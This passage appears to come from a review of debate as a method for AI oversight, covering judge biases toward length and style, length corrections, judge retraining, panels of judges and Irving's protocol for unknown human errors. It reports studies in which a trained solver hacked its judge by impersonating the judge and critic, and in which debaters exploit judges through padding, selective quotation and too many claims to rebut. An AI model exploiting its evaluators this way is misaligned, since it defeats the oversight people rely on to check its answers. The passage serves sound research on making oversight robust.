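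Kenton and colleagues' runs don't clearly show a shift from length to emphasis under tighter word limits. Their critic used bold text and emphatic language at the 150-word limit, but a simple shift should have been strongest at 50 words. Perhaps a critic with only 50 words has none to spare for emphasis. A program could remove bold type and capitals more easily than invented quotations.

Restricting the answer format did not help a solver without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues had the solver write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check small pieces in order. The solver's accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell faster. They suspect that following the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics.

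### Equal limits and matched lengths

Equal word limits don't stop the false side from making more claims than its opponent can rebut, as in the earlier example, where each claim took 15 words and each rebuttal took 60. Changing the limit doesn't help much. With 60 words each, a true side that only rebuts can answer one of four claims, and with 600 words each, ten of forty. With 50 words each, it can't finish a single rebuttal.

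Giving the true side more words would solve this, but the developer doesn't know which side that is. Limiting the number of claims is more practical. If each side may make only two claims, 120 words are enough to rebut both. Kenton and colleagues' usual prompt similarly told the critic to stop after a "single, decisive point". Someone has to decide what counts as one claim, however, because a debater can evade the limit by packing several assertions into one sentence, such as "The captain, who had already sold the map, lied about the storm."

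Another option is to match the lengths after the debaters have written their speeches. A program can cut the longer speech to the length of the shorter one, but the false side can then write a single sentence and have most of its opponent's evidence deleted. Rejecting speeches outside a fixed range, as Khan and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Correcting verdicts for length

A developer can also adjust the verdict instead of the speeches. One example is AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares other models' answers with those of a baseline model. Models could raise their scores by writing longer answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) introduced a statistical correction for length.

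*RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the method fits a logistic regression to predict the judge's preference from the instruction, the competing model and the difference in length. It then recalculates the preference with the length difference set to zero. This raised the test's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots, from 0.93 to 0.98. In the debate above, the correction would add back the 1.5 that the true side lost by being brief, returning its chance of winning to 73%.

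A later paper, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), found cases in which the length correction gave badly wrong results. It compared the win rates of three kinds of GPT-4 answer under human raters, the uncorrected AI judge and the length-corrected AI judge.

| Kind of answer | Human raters | AI judge, uncorrected | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
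| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The figures corrected for length were further from the human ones in every row. People probably disliked the concise answers partly because they left things out, and the correction treated this dislike as a bias. The paper's alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, and its results were within about a point of those from human raters making the same comparison. But people can also be biased towards length, so a judge that agrees with them isn't necessarily accurate.

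A correction that works before training may fail afterwards, because debaters learn which extra words persuade the judge. Suppose the developer measures β as 0.5 before training, but after training each extra hundred words moves the judge by 0.8. The false side's 300 extra words then move the judge by 2.4, and the correction removes only 1.5. The true side wins 52% of the time instead of 73%. The debaters may also switch to a style the regression doesn't include.

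Refitting the regression to the trained debates doesn't work either if the false side always writes 300 words more, because the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the evidence. It estimates the length bias, β, at only 0.17, and correcting for that leaves the verdict no better than chance. The developer would have to keep measuring β during training by shortening randomly chosen speeches and asking the judge to decide again.

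### Judges that ignore style

The simplest way to lower β is to tell the judge to disregard style. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore persuasive language, but the solver trained without a critic still learned to hack the judge. That solver impersonated the judge and the critic, and a judge looking for flowery rhetoric might not recognise this as persuasion.

Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions at once, hoping that a correct one would make a wrong one easier to spot. The solver hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that saw only one solution, because the judge comparing two solutions based its preferences on things other than correctness.

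A more thorough approach is to keep retraining the judge on what the current debaters produce. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* tested this on a successor to Irving and colleagues' digit game, comparing debate with consultancy, which has no opponent. With a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. With retrained judges, the two methods were about equally effective, so retraining may give some of the same benefit as an opponent.

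When the judge was frozen, debate also barely outperformed averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections from the image. The opponent therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent from exploiting the judge, and much less by revealing the truth.

Retraining the judge requires correct answers, which developers don't have for the questions debate is meant for. They could train it on easier questions, but a judge that learned to trust concise speeches on those might be wrong to trust them on harder ones.

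Making a judge ignore style entirely may also discard useful information. In UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science* notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness without being experts themselves, and asks whether AI models give similar signals. Such signals would remain informative after debate training only if untruthful debaters found them hard to copy.

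### Quotations and claims the judge can check

Verified quotations raise the evidence edge when the judge can't see the source, as in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge. A debater can still mislead the judge by quoting selectively. If a character says "I killed him" as a joke, a program that checks quotations will verify the line even though it isn't a confession.

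In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied a judge that can see everything and must decide whether to trust a critic. One model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, assessed the answer. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those it gave when only the solver argued, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They also looked at how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

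| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two gains aren't statistically significant. In the first three pairs, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the last two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it.

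Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when both conditions hold. That is plausible, but five pairs can't show which condition matters more, because both held or both failed in every pair. The successful pairs were also the most capable. The same researchers' June 2026 rewrite, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

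The benefit came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, they accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards those answers.

Training might weaken this remedy, though. The judges in the successful pairs ended up about as accurate as their critics, and those critics could agree with a good answer. But Kenton and colleagues' trained critic objected to nearly everything. A judge learns almost nothing from the fact that such a critic disagrees, so it has to check whether the objection is right.

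A debater can make that harder by raising more claims than the judge has time to check. Random checks would help. If three of a debater's ten claims are false, checking two at random finds at least one falsehood 53% of the time. In the earlier example, where an exposed lie lost the debater twice as much as an unexposed one gained, that would be enough to make lying a net loss on average. But the debater can lie only in claims that nobody can check.

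### Panels of judges

A panel can outperform its members if they make different mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if its members judge independently and each is right more than half the time.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply this idea to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). They show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also warn that a jury has to withstand the worst claims debaters can steer it towards, so good average performance isn't enough.

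Diversity among judges affects whether a larger panel reduces errors. Suppose a favoured style misleads each judge in 30% of debates, and the judges are otherwise always right. A larger panel makes fewer errors if the style misleads each judge independently, but is no better than one judge if it misleads them all in the same debates.

| Number of judges | Majority wrong, separate errors | Majority wrong, shared errors |
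|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 30% |
| 7 | 13% | 30% |
| 9 | 10% | 30% |

Averaging the judges' log-odds instead of counting votes doesn't remove a shared bias either. The average is e + β̄(s_T − s_F), where β̄ is the judges' average bias, so the effect of style disappears only if the judges' biases cancel out. The five judges in Soumik's filler test had preferences for length between −0.12 and +0.44, averaging +0.18. A panel of all five would be much less biased than Llama alone, but debaters could still gain by padding.

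Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and of AI models. With majority voting, people's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest final accuracy, 65.3%, compared with 57.6% for individual judges in the ordinary debate condition. The voting figures come from reanalysing individual verdicts, so they don't show how people would behave if they knew a vote would follow. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

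The AI judges benefited less. Carro and colleagues prompted some judges to start with a true belief about the general topic and others with a false one. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, voting did not significantly improve results, and seven judges did no better than three. When three judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion in these uniform panels also favoured wrong views. The rates below are for judges who were in the minority after the debate.

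| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In mixed panels the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The evidence for the reversal is strong with seven judges but not with three. Carro and colleagues gave the mixed panels different personas as well as different models, so either could explain the improvement. The wrong views may also have prevailed because the prompt instilled false beliefs more firmly than true ones.

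These results support Voudouris and colleagues' warning about shared errors, but the biases studied were prior beliefs, not preferences for style. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting in mixed panels, the arrangement that does best in the calculation. Even a mixed panel could fail if training led debaters to a style that most of its members liked.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

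Most of these remedies are easier to apply when developers know what sways the judge. In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving considers errors that nobody can locate. He assumes the human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and looks for a protocol that stays safe wherever those errors are.

In his proposal, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. The debate can include smaller questions for a human to answer. Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all possible questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the human's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every possible pattern of errors on up to a fraction ε of the questions.

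For example, if Alice's case depends on a single human answer, Bob can mark that question and win. If she has two independent arguments, he has to defeat both. The protocol makes it harder to win with a false statement that exploits a human error, but Alice also loses if her argument for a true statement isn't robust enough.

Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to his saved state after every answer, so he can't adapt his rule as the debate goes on, and a sample of questions can show whether he marks too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy before the debate began, which could be very hard.

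The protocol also depends on which questions the fraction is measured over. Suppose a person is wrong about 1% of the questions people ordinarily face. If trained debaters draw half of their questions from that 1%, the person will be wrong about half of them. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

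A preference for style may not fit the assumption, because it can change any close verdict. Length decided 40 of the hundred hypothetical debates at the start. An ε of 0.4 would let Bob rewrite so many answers that Alice could hardly prove anything. Irving leaves errors in known places to other methods, and a measured bias towards length is probably such an error.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. He also doubted that many arguments would survive. If there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob can mark 1,000 of them. If he chooses his rule after seeing the statement, and Alice's argument depends on 300 human answers, he can rewrite all 300.

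A reply to his comment suggests estimating ε by having teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. Alternatively, it suggests raising ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful work, then lowering ε a little. That would show how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but people might still be wrong more often than that.
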